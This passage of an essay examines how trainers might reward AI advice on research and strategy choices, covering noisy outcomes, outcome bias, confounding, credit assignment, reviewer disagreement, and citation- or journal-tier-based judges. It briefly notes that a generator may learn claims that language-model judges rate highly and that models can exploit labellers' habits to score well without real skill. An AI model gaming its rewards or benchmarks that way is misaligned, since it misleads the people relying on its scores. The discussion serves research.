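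A scientist whose ability never changed would have no predictable best year. Random timing therefore doesn't imply that scientific success is luck, though people sometimes cite this result as proof that it is. In the model, the fixed factor differs greatly between scientists, while the random draw determines which of a scientist's papers does best. A reward based on one paper's citations would therefore mix real differences between scientists with a lot of noise.

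Lu Liu and colleagues later questioned whether the draws are independent. They reported in *Nature* in 2018 that scientists' most-cited papers tend to cluster in "hot streaks", although a streak can begin at almost any point in a career. The clustering may reflect something besides luck, such as a good choice of problem that leads to several highly cited papers. But it could also come from a new collaborator or a sudden fashion for the topic, and citation records alone do not distinguish these explanations.

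### Judges who know how it turned out

If outcomes are this noisy, a trainer could ask people to score the decision instead, by reading what the director knew at the time and judging whether funding A was sensible. But people find it hard to ignore the result once they know it.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles along with their results, and asked people to rate the thinking behind each decision. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, who gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online. In their scenario, a 55-year-old man with heart disease could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients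 die from it. Some participants read that he or his physician chose the operation and it succeeded, while others read that it failed.

Participants who read that the decision led to a success rated it between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read that it led to a failure. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating in the success group was higher than roughly 78% to 86% of ratings in the failure group. The original experiment found smaller gaps, of 0.21 to 0.53 standard deviations, but it showed each participant both versions, and some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. People who said that outcomes should not count also showed the bias (0.64 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.08).

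Judges can reasonably give some weight to the outcome when they don't know everything the decision-maker knew. Suppose good decisions succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 40%. After seeing one success, a judge who started out undecided should raise the probability that the decision was good from 50% to 60%. In the medical scenario, participants already had the relevant odds, so the result should not have changed their judgment of the decision.

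This matters for any training data drawn from case studies or company histories, because their writers knew the outcome. A trainer can hide the result from the judges, but then the judges' opinion is the only signal.

### The options nobody tried

Records also leave out most of the options. A funder that receives 1,000 proposals and backs 200 never learns how the other 800 would have done. Conditional forecasts and decision markets can give numerical predictions for untried options, but not observed outcomes.

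The missing results distort what a learner infers from the others. Suppose half of all proposals have a strong idea and half, independently, have a strong team. The chance of success starts at 10%, and a strong idea adds 20 percentage points while a strong team adds 40. The funder backs every proposal that has at least one.

Among the funded proposals with a strong idea, half also have a strong team and succeed 70% of the time. The other half succeed 30% of the time, so the average is 50%. Every funded proposal with a weak idea has a strong team, because the funder would otherwise have rejected it, and these also succeed 50% of the time. A reward model trained only on the ideas and the results would therefore give no weight to the strength of the idea. Recording the strength of the team would fix the problem in this example, but funders also select on impressions they never record.

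### Many choices, one result

Project A's final result also depends on many decisions. Over five years, its team will choose equipment, hire people and drop lines of work. Working out how much each choice contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

Sometimes a choice has no fixed contribution to find. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, uses a model, based on work by the economist Eric Van den Steen, in which a project's revenue has two sources. Each decision earns something if it suits the outside world, and each pair of decisions earns something if the two fit together. For decision $k$, with choice $d_k$, the revenue is

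$$R_k=\alpha_k\,\mathbf{1}(d_k=T_k)+\sum_{l\neq k}\gamma_{kl}\,\mathbf{1}\big((d_k,d_l)\in T_{kl}\big)$$

where $T_k$ is the choice that would be right in isolation and $T_{kl}$ is the set of pairs that fit. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, while $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma_{kl}$ say how much each kind of success is worth.

Suppose a company that mass-produces cheap furniture is considering a move to the luxury market. Luxury is the better market by \$2 million, and production that suits the market is worth another \$5 million. If the company moves to luxury but keeps its mass-production lines, it gains \$2 million and loses \$5 million. If it has already switched to small-batch production, the same move gains \$7 million. The choice of market is therefore worth −\$3 million or +\$7 million, depending on what the production department did.

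A trainer could avoid dividing credit among decisions by scoring whole strategies, but ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 possible strategies. In Van den Steen's theory, a decision is more strategic when it interacts strongly with others, so the most strategic decisions are the ones whose separate contributions are hardest to identify.

Reinforcement learning has trouble with long chains of choices even when the choices don't interact. When an attempt gets only one score at the end, the basic update raises or lowers the probability of all its steps together, so a good step in a failed attempt becomes less likely. These errors average out only over many attempts, and the number required grows with the length of the chain.

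For example, suppose each step is equally likely to be good or bad, and each good step adds one point to the final score. With a single step, you can tell from the score whether it was good. With 100 steps, the other 99 give the total a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the effect of any one step is about 0.2 standard deviations. By the formula above, detecting that effect takes about 390 attempts with the good step and 390 with the bad one. With 10,000 steps, it takes about 39,000 of each. More generally, if each of $T$ steps independently adds variance $\sigma^2$, the total has variance $T\sigma^2$. Each step's update is multiplied by that total, so the update also gets noisier as $T$ grows.

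Engineers reduce this noise with a baseline, a prediction of the score that they subtract before the update. The programming example used a simple baseline, the average score of the eight attempts, which kept answers from getting credit just because the question was easy. A more refined version predicts the final score before and after each step and credits the step with the change. This removes much of the luck that comes after the step, but it replaces the final result with a prediction, which is a surrogate and can be wrong for the same reasons as other surrogates.

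Another technique, hindsight credit assignment, comes from a 2019 paper by Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues. It credits a choice for a success only if the choice is more common among successes than among all attempts.

In the funding example, A makes up 50% of the director's recorded choices but 65% of the successes, so hindsight credit assignment would reward it. A baseline equal to the overall success rate of 40% produces the same error, with an average credit of +0.12 for A and −0.12 for B. Both errors disappear if the learner knows the funding conditions. In good conditions, A makes up 80% of both choices and successes, and a baseline of 60% gives both projects an average credit of zero. These techniques can therefore make better use of recorded information, but they can't supply a missing confounder or the result of an option that nobody tried.

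### Letting chance make the choice

The most reliable fix for confounding is to choose at random. If the director tossed a coin between A and B, each would get the same share of good and bad conditions, and both would succeed 40% of the time. This works even for conditions that nobody recorded.

Reinforcement learning gets this benefit automatically when a model samples its own actions and a computer carries them out, as in coding. The benefit disappears when the trainer uses old records of human choices, or when a human decides which advice to follow. A simulated company would restore it if the simulation were realistic enough.

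At least one randomised trial has tested AI business advice in the real world. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, many of them selling food or clothing. They gave 322 access to an assistant built on GPT-4 that answered questions over WhatsApp, and kept 318 as a control group. They surveyed participants about revenue and profit three times before the assistant became available and four times afterwards, all between May and November 2023. About 97% of participants completed every survey.

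The published article reports no statistically detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant. Those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%, but according to Otis and colleagues' appendix, that is not significant at the 5% level ($p=0.07$). The difference between the two groups is better supported ($p=0.01$, or 0.02 after correcting for multiple tests).

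The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to come from which suggestions they acted on. Otis and colleagues contrast generic advice to cut prices, which might hurt a business, with a more specific suggestion to rent out new gaming accessories, which might help.

This is a far better evaluation signal than comparing owners who happen to use AI with those who don't, but it would make a poor reward signal. The whole trial produced one average effect for one assistant, and that effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the formula above, the smallest effect that groups of 320 can reliably detect is about 0.22 standard deviations. Repeated surveys and adjustment for earlier performance lower that threshold, but splitting the sample into strong and weak businesses raises it. Otis and colleagues also randomised only access to the assistant,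 and the owners chose which of its suggestions to follow. Scoring a suggestion by the results of the owners who followed it would therefore bring the confounding back.

A trainer could get closer to a usable reward by having the assistant write several suggestions and a program pick one at random to show the business owner. With thousands of businesses and quick results, this might work for advice about prices or stock. It would still favour advice whose benefits appear within a few months.

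Lotteries can serve a similar purpose in research funding. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for its Explorer Grants since 2013, after reviewers remove the proposals that don't qualify. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels cannot separate proposals near the funding line. Funders adopted these schemes mainly to be fair and to save effort, but a lottery also makes the winners and losers comparable, so later differences between them estimate the effect of getting the grant, although some losers will find money elsewhere.

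That is still not the effect of choosing A over B, but funders could design a lottery to produce more useful labels. They could record each proposal's features before the draw and include a few proposals that reviewers disliked, which would supply some of the missing results. They would have to spend money on projects that look weak, and a funder that makes 20 awards a year would still face the 157-year wait for small effects. Lotteries are not an option for the largest decisions. No government would choose its main source of energy by lot, and doing so would produce only one result to learn from.

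## Expert preferences as labels, and what disagreement does to them

The director can ask experts which project they prefer before either one begins, instead of waiting for a result that comes late and depends partly on luck. The experts can answer within days, their answers don't depend on later events, and they can judge project B even if nobody ever funds it. Engineers can train a reward model on a few thousand such choices. But experts often prefer different projects, and how a trainer should handle the disagreement depends on its cause.

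### Three reasons to disagree

Suppose three experts would rather fund project B than project A. One misread A's budget by a factor of ten. The second read the proposal correctly but believes A's method will fail on larger samples. The third expects both projects to succeed but would rather have B's tool for many laboratories than A's treatment for a rare disease.

The misreading is noise, since the same expert might have read the budget correctly on another day, and such errors tend to cancel out over many experts. The doubt about larger samples is a belief that an experiment could settle. Until someone runs it, asking more experts mostly shows how common the doubt is. Mistaken beliefs can also cancel out if experts form them independently, but people in one field read the same papers and can share the same mistake, as nearly all nineteenth-century physicists did about the aether. The preference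 for a widely useful tool is a value, and no experiment will settle it.

Averaging over more experts reliably removes only the noise in their labels, not differences in what they prefer. If 60% of a field would rather have the tool, 40% would rather have the treatment, and everyone reads carefully, a random panel of 11 votes for the tool about 75% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger panel is much more consistent, but 40% of the field still disagrees with its usual choice without having made a mistake.

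A reward model trained on the individual votes would score the tool about 0.4 higher, which corresponds to a 60% chance of being preferred. It would learn the same gap if every expert slightly favoured the tool and chose it 60% of the time, so the score alone doesn't show whether the experts are divided or all share the same weak preference.

### Reviewing the same papers twice

Some of the best evidence on expert disagreement comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

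| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached different decisions | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | about half |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees disagreed on only a quarter of all papers because both rejected most of them. The 2021 figure also slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 27%.

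The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. On another 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite verdicts. A trainer who treats a unanimous panel's verdict as a certain label will therefore sometimes be wrong about how the next panel would vote.

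Some of these disagreements were close calls. The 2021 rate falls to 16% if a paper counts as agreed whenever a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. Careless reading is unlikely to explain all the rest. In a separate survey, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together. The co-authors presumably knew the papers well, but they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

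Duplicate reviewing takes a lot of extra work, but simulation may be an easier way to estimate the noise. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees using records from another conference, ICLR, and its result for 2021 closely matches the 23% that NeurIPS measured.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would always agree if they both picked papers by the number of references. They therefore compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores barely predicted citations. Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, however, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

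Two things weaken that conclusion. The accepted papers had all passed the same bar, which leaves less variation for a score to explain, and citations measure attention rather than quality. Still, the pattern is a concern for using reviewers' scores as a reward, because the scores seem least informative about the strongest papers, and training pushes a model toward that end of the range.

Those experiments used finished papers, whereas project A is only a proposal. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported a closer test, in which 43 reviewers rated 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. Reviewers also didn't agree on how many strengths and weaknesses should correspond to a given rating. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, so the applications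 were all good, and reviewers would probably have agreed more if the sample had included some very weak ones.

### How many judges a reliable label needs

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.34 for the 2021 NeurIPS committees. It is lower for individual reviewers, at 0.17 in a meta-analysis of 48 peer-review studies cited in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026).

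A trainer can compensate by averaging several judges. If one judge has reliability $\rho$, meaning the correlation between two judges' scores of the same items, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ judges:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If one judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.17, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.38 for the average of three judges and 0.62 for eight. Reaching 0.8, a common target, takes about 20 judges. These estimates are rough because the 0.17 is a kappa, which is not exactly the correlation the formula requires. If the single-judge reliability were 0.34, eight judges would be enough to reach 0.8.

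Proposals may need far more judges. Gong and colleagues had 48 journal editors and editorial board members, along with 174 junior researchers, rate short pitches for management research. The pitches gave the question and the theory but no methods or results. Agreement within these panels was barely above chance (kappa between 0.03 and 0.05), which is one reason Gong and colleagues train models on journal tiers instead. If one judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.04, a trainer would need 96 judges per pitch to raise it to 0.8.

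The formula also treats all disagreement as noise. A reliability of 0.8 means that a second panel of 20 from the same pool would give similar scores. In the field that divides 60 to 40 over tools and treatments, a larger panel would also give more reliable scores, but the experts would still be divided.

Another assumption is that the judges work independently. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that divides each 2014 review score into a part common to all reviewers of the paper, a part for the reviewer's general harshness, and a part for the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. With harshness removed, the common and personal parts had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27), which implies a single-reviewer reliability of 0.5. By the formula, the average scores of two three-person committees should then correlate at 0.75, but they correlated at 0.55. One possible explanation is that reviewers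 on the same committee influenced each other, which would make them look more reliable than they were.

### TASTE, a benchmark built from researchers' preferences

A trainer could try to get better judgments from a few judges instead of hiring 20 per proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) does this for AI safety research. It tests whether a model can predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

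Its proposals come from an AI system. The team started with 93 proposals that human researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. The final set has three proposals for each of 45 questions, or 135 in total.

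Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field judged the proposals. For each question, four of them scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair, who had not been part of that discussion. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

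| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not produce the headline improvement from 53% to 68%. Across all judgments, agreement fell slightly after discussion, and only the judgments that researchers still felt strongly about afterwards agreed clearly more than chance. The 68% comes from just 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points either way, and the rise from 59% within the strong-confidence group could be luck. Baig and colleagues do have one other piece of evidence that discussion helps. Averaging a strongly confident researcher's first score with their partner's gave 57% agreement, no better than the first scores alone.

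The discussions also show why the researchers disagreed. A language model summarised the transcripts and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause, so the shares are approximate:

- **Noise (28%).** One researcher had misread the proposal (17%), both found the text confusing (6%), or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question (5%).
- **Beliefs (32%).** The researchers had different expectations about what would work (23%), or one didn't know about relevant earlier work (9%).
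- **Values (21%).** They gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty.

The remaining 19% had other causes. Baig and colleagues did not group the causes under noise, beliefs and values themselves, but this grouping may explain why talking helped so little overall. Misreadings and unfamiliarity with earlier papers, which a conversation can fix, caused 26% of the disagreements. Different expectations and different values caused 44%, and an hour's discussion is unlikely to change either.

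For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40. That left 92 pairs. On the 85 pairs where other researchers had a preference, they agreed with the label 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of human accuracy.

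The 19 models tested scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, improving from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. But on 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so even Fable 5's best score is at the edge of what luck could produce.

When two proposals answered the same question, the models often chose the one that answered it more directly, which fairly clearly caused some of their errors. Judges were supposed to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, since all the proposals answered it adequately. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points, although only 18 pairs shared a question.

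### What the filter leaves out

The filter removed most of the data. Of the 353 post-discussion comparisons between proposals for the same question, 65 came from a strongly confident researcher, and only 19 of those also had scores two points apart. The benchmark has 92 pairs mainly because it also compares proposals written for different questions.

The pairs left after filtering are mostly easy cases. A director rarely needs help choosing between an excellent proposal and a poor one, but she may well need it when her advisers disagree about two strong ones. A model trained on those pairs would still score the two strong proposals, but it would have learned nothing about such choices. Proposals that divide experts may also include the field's boldest ideas, because an idea that breaks with common beliefs will probably seem brilliant to some judges and wrong to others.

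Filtering labels by confidence also favors researchers who are more confident. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. The other researchers' agreement with those labels is somewhat reassuring, but the benchmark still depends heavily on two people's preferences.

A trainer could instead keep the contested pairs and record how the judges divided and why. If a judge misread something, the pair could be judged again. Judges who disagree because they hold different beliefs could state them as predictions, such as the chance that A's method works on larger samples, which someone could later check. If they disagree because they hold different values, the trainer would have to decide whose values should count.

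### How wrong labels limit a measured score

Even a perfect judge will get a poor score if the labels are wrong. Suppose each label names the better of two proposals and is right 77% of the time. A judge who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9\times0.77+0.1\times0.23\approx0.72$$

The judge therefore scores about 72%, and a perfect judge would score 77%. In general, if the judge's true accuracy is $a$ and the labels' accuracy is $q$, the measured accuracy is

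$$m=aq+(1-a)(1-q)$$

With $q=0.77$, each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.54 points to the measured score, so a benchmark needs more pairs to detect small differences between models.

TASTE's 77% is the rate at which two sets of researchers agreed. The labels could be right more often than that, so this cap doesn't apply directly. If both sets were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 87% of the time, since $0.87^2+0.13^2\approx0.77$, and a perfect judge could then score about 87%. The calculation also assumes that every pair has a right answer, which is doubtful when researchers differ in their values.

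A model can exceed the cap if it shares the labellers' mistakes. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' past judgments, the models often relied on simple rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that used such rules well could score highly on the benchmark without being any better at recognizing good research.

Noise can also make unequal things look equal. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the tie doesn't show that the AI system had caught up. They could have produced the same result even if one kind of proposal had been much better, and Baig and colleagues attribute it mostly to noise.

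Training tolerates random label errors better than measurement does. If labels are right 77% of the time, the better proposal still gets the higher reward on average, but the gap shrinks to 54% of what it would be with perfect labels. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so training needs roughly 3.4 times as many.

### Learning one researcher's taste

If researchers value different things, a trainer could model each researcher separately instead of combining their preferences into one verdict. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tried this with seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms.

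Their system first scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. These scores are the same for everyone. It then predicts a researcher's choice from the differences between the two proposals:

$$U_u(A,B)=\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_{u,k}\,\big(s_k(A)-s_k(B)\big)$$

Here $s_k$ is a proposal's score on criterion $k$, and $w_{u,k}$ is how much researcher $u$ cares about that criterion. If the sum is positive, the system predicts that the researcher prefers A. It first learns weights for the whole field from AI judges that have access to each project's outcome, then adjusts them using 15 of the researcher's own choices. It can also add rules for cases the weights don't capture.

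Fan and colleagues tested the system on ten new choices per researcher. It had to predict the same winner whichever proposal came first, and choices the researcher felt sure about counted for more. The full system scored 0.693. A language model given the 15 choices and asked to predict the rest scored 0.479, so the structured approach seems much better than simple prompting. But the system scored 0.680 before any personal adjustment. Over 70 test choices, learning individual taste added about one correct prediction, far too little to show that it works.

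The results for two of the researchers show what the method could offer and how unreliable it still is. They judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. A single ranking can't match both researchers on any of those five, but the personal models matched both on three. With the personal models, correct predictions rose from four to eight out of ten for one researcher and fell from seven to six for the other.

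A live test with 20 researchers from several fields compared the personalised ranking with one that a language model produced from the same history. When the two rankings disagreed and one proposal received more attention (meaning the researcher opened, refined or adopted it), that proposal was the personalised choice 68% of the time. The ranking is therefore useful for finding ideas a researcher will like, but this result is no evidence that the ideas are good.

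A personal model also doesn't separate values from beliefs. If a researcher always rejects one technique because she wrongly thinks it can't scale, the model will learn those rejections as part of her taste. Training an adviser on such a model would reward the adviser for agreeing with her, even when she is mistaken.

### Investors' judgments at Bridgewater

Little has been published on training models with expert preferences about strategy. The investment firm Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes related work, although it is a company's account of its own product. The firm wanted a model to pick out documents that its investors would find relevant, a judgment the investors make easily but struggle to explain. Leading models were right about 50% of the time on six such tasks when given a simple instruction. Detailed instructions from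 the firm's experts raised accuracy to the mid-70s.

Bridgewater then turned to reinforcement learning. It first bought labels from people who were not investors, but many of the labels were wrong and models trained on them did poorly. To avoid paying experts to check every label, the firm trained a model on the cheap labels and sent its investors only the examples where the model's answer differed from the label. This finds random errors efficiently, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that the labellers made consistently, because the model would learn to make the same mistake.

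A model trained on the corrected labels reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the best general-purpose model the firm tested, and cost about a fourteenth as much per task to run. Bridgewater doesn't report how often two of its investors agree, so 84.7% could be close to the highest accuracy their disagreement allows or well below it. The labels also cover only which documents deserve attention, and an investor can be right that an article about tariffs matters to US markets and still lose money trading on it.

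## Publication and citation records as labels

Expert labels are expensive, especially if each proposal needs 20 or more judges. Published papers already have labels that cost a trainer almost nothing. Reviewers and editors decided which journal or conference would take each paper, and other researchers decided whether to cite it. There are millions of these decisions, enough to train a reward model that could score projects A and B within seconds.

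### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. The team began with 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to 2024. Raw citation counts favour older papers and busier fields, so they paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

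A language model, the judge, reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing, and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair. If $y$ is the paper that really has more citations and $\hat y_i$ is the pick in attempt $i$, the reward is

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat y_i=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training checks the model's answers against citation counts, much as it checks them against known solutions in mathematics, but this only establishes whether the model is right about citations.

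Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs of papers with wider citation gaps, each at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. A second test used 904 pairs of papers from 2025.

| Judge | Main test | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
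| Small model (4 billion weights), untrained | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| Small model, trained | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Larger model (30 billion weights), untrained | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Larger model, trained | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6% | not reported |

The larger judge beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking by only 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be luck, and GPT-5.4 was better on computer science. The judge's improvement over the untrained model is much too large to be luck. Remembering famous papers doesn't explain it either, because the improvement was just as large on papers from the last four months of 2025, after the untrained model's release. The citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when the papers were roughly 7 to 19 months old, so the test shows that the judge can predict early citations but gives little evidence about long-term influence.

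Prestige could also explain the result, since a judge could learn which topics famous laboratories work on. To check this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs of papers from the same computer science professor, in the same subfield and the same quarter. They also built 245 pairs of papers on very similar topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on both sets. The same-professor test is the closest of these to the director's choice between A and B, although the two papers may have had different students, co-authors and budgets.

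The judge also got better at predicting other measures, including conference review scores and how much online attention a paper received. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned something general about scientific value. However, the improvement in predicting online attention is equally consistent with the judge having learned what attracts attention.

### From judging papers to proposing ideas

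In the second stage, Tong and colleagues used the small judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. An idea that nobody has carried out has no citations, so the judge supplies the reward. The generator writes a group of $G=8$ ideas, the judge compares every pair (28 comparisons), and each idea's reward is the share of its rivals that it beats:

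$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

Here $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers idea $o_i$ to idea $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. An idea that beats five of its seven rivals gets a reward of 0.71. The average reward across the eight ideas is always 0.5, however good they are, so this signal can rank ideas but can't show whether any of them is worth funding.

Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) evaluated the results by voting on which of two ideas would get more citations. The larger of the two generators that Tong and colleagues trained beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. It won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from the three voting models, up from 30.3% before training, but still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

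Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody judged these ideas or carried them out. The voting models also answered the same question, word for word, as the judge that had supplied the reward. Their majority vote did pick the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but the abstracts of those papers described finished work. An invented abstract can claim anything, and a generator may learn to write claims that language models rate highly.

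One comparison supports that worry. When Tong and colleagues used the small model as the judge without training it on citations, the generator still beat its earlier version 73.0% of the time, so most of the measured improvement didn't depend on citation data.

### Journal tier as the label

Gong and colleagues instead used the standing of the journal. Experts sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers, and a paper's label was its journal's tier. A language model then rewrote each paper as a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the authors and the journal.

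Gong and colleagues trained small models on these pitches by direct fine-tuning. The trainer shows the model a pitch with the correct tier and adjusts its weights to make that answer more likely, without the model making attempts of its own. On new pitches, where guessing would score 25%, the best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). In management, the best model scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of the study's panel of editors and an average of 31.1% for 11 leading general-purpose models.

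The comparison with the editors is less impressive than it looks. Their 41.6% covers only the 89 of 120 pitches without a tied vote, and each pitch had only about three ratings. More importantly, the editors rated the quality of the idea, while the model had been trained on 4,479 examples to predict the journal. An editor who thought a top journal had published a weak idea would count as wrong, even if the idea was weak.

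The general-purpose models also had trouble with the four-tier scale itself. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest. They did much better at choosing between two pitches. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the higher-tier pitch 77.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 78.7%, compared with 84.3% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. A tournament like the one that trained the idea generator needs only such comparisons, so the 31.1% understates how useful these models are as a source of rewards.

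Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the management pitches. The model reasoned in writing before naming a tier. It earned 1 point for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, but nothing if its reasoning pointed to a different tier from its answer. It reached 40.3%, well below every fine-tuned model. Gong and colleagues suggest that people judge ideas by a tacit sense of quality, which a model learns better from examples than from written reasoning.

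This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one field and one training set-up, and the two methods started from different models. Reinforcement learning worked well for Tong and colleagues' judge. The result also concerns only how to train the judge. A fine-tuned judge could still provide rewards for training an idea generator with reinforcement learning, which Gong and colleagues did not test.

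It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned models learned more than surface clues. Gong and colleagues argue that they did, because the same models scored near chance before fine-tuning. But a model can't use a clue until it learns which tier the clue goes with. The article describes the pitches as free of methods, but its published examples mention an experiment on job applicants and a survey of couples. The top tier in management includes *Academy of Management Review*, which publishes theory and no new data, so if a pitch mentions no study, that is a clue that it came from the top tier.

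When pitches were cut to two or three sentences, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 dropped only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller model dropped from 57.5% to 33.3%.

### Do journal tiers escape the case against citations?

Gong and colleagues prefer tiers to citations because citations take years to accumulate, depend on the venue's prestige and the authors' networks, and are unavailable to reviewers when they decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

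Journal tier is a fast label because it is available the day a paper is published, but that may still be years after someone chose the project.

The objection about prestige applies at least as strongly to tiers, because a journal's tier is its prestige. In seven of the eight fields, the experts checked their tiers against outside evidence that included journals' citation statistics, so a tier label also partly reflects the average citations of the journal's other papers. That average is a cruder measure than the paper's own citation count. Author networks can also influence acceptance wherever editors or reviewers know who wrote a paper.

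Reviewers decide a paper's tier without knowing how it will be received, but they have read the complete paper, including its results, whereas the director has only a proposal. Gong and colleagues accept that good execution can get a modest idea into a top journal and poor execution can keep a strong one out. They treat this as noise that lowers the highest achievable accuracy. It could also be a bias, if well-funded teams favour certain kinds of idea and execute them better.

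### Predicting citations without the results

Tong and colleagues' judge also had an advantage over the director, because published abstracts usually include the findings. *TastyBench*, an early-stage research update, describes a test without that advantage. The test covers 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. The team ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which each paper gained citations over its first 15 months.

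A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and the team used these comparisons to rank the ideas with Elo, the chess rating system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted citation velocity poorly. It made no difference whether the models were asked which project to pursue or which had gained citations faster. Summaries of 300 to 400 words, available for 25 of the papers, did not help much. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the full introduction and methods sections, which often discuss results, raised the correlation between its ranking and the real one to 0.525.

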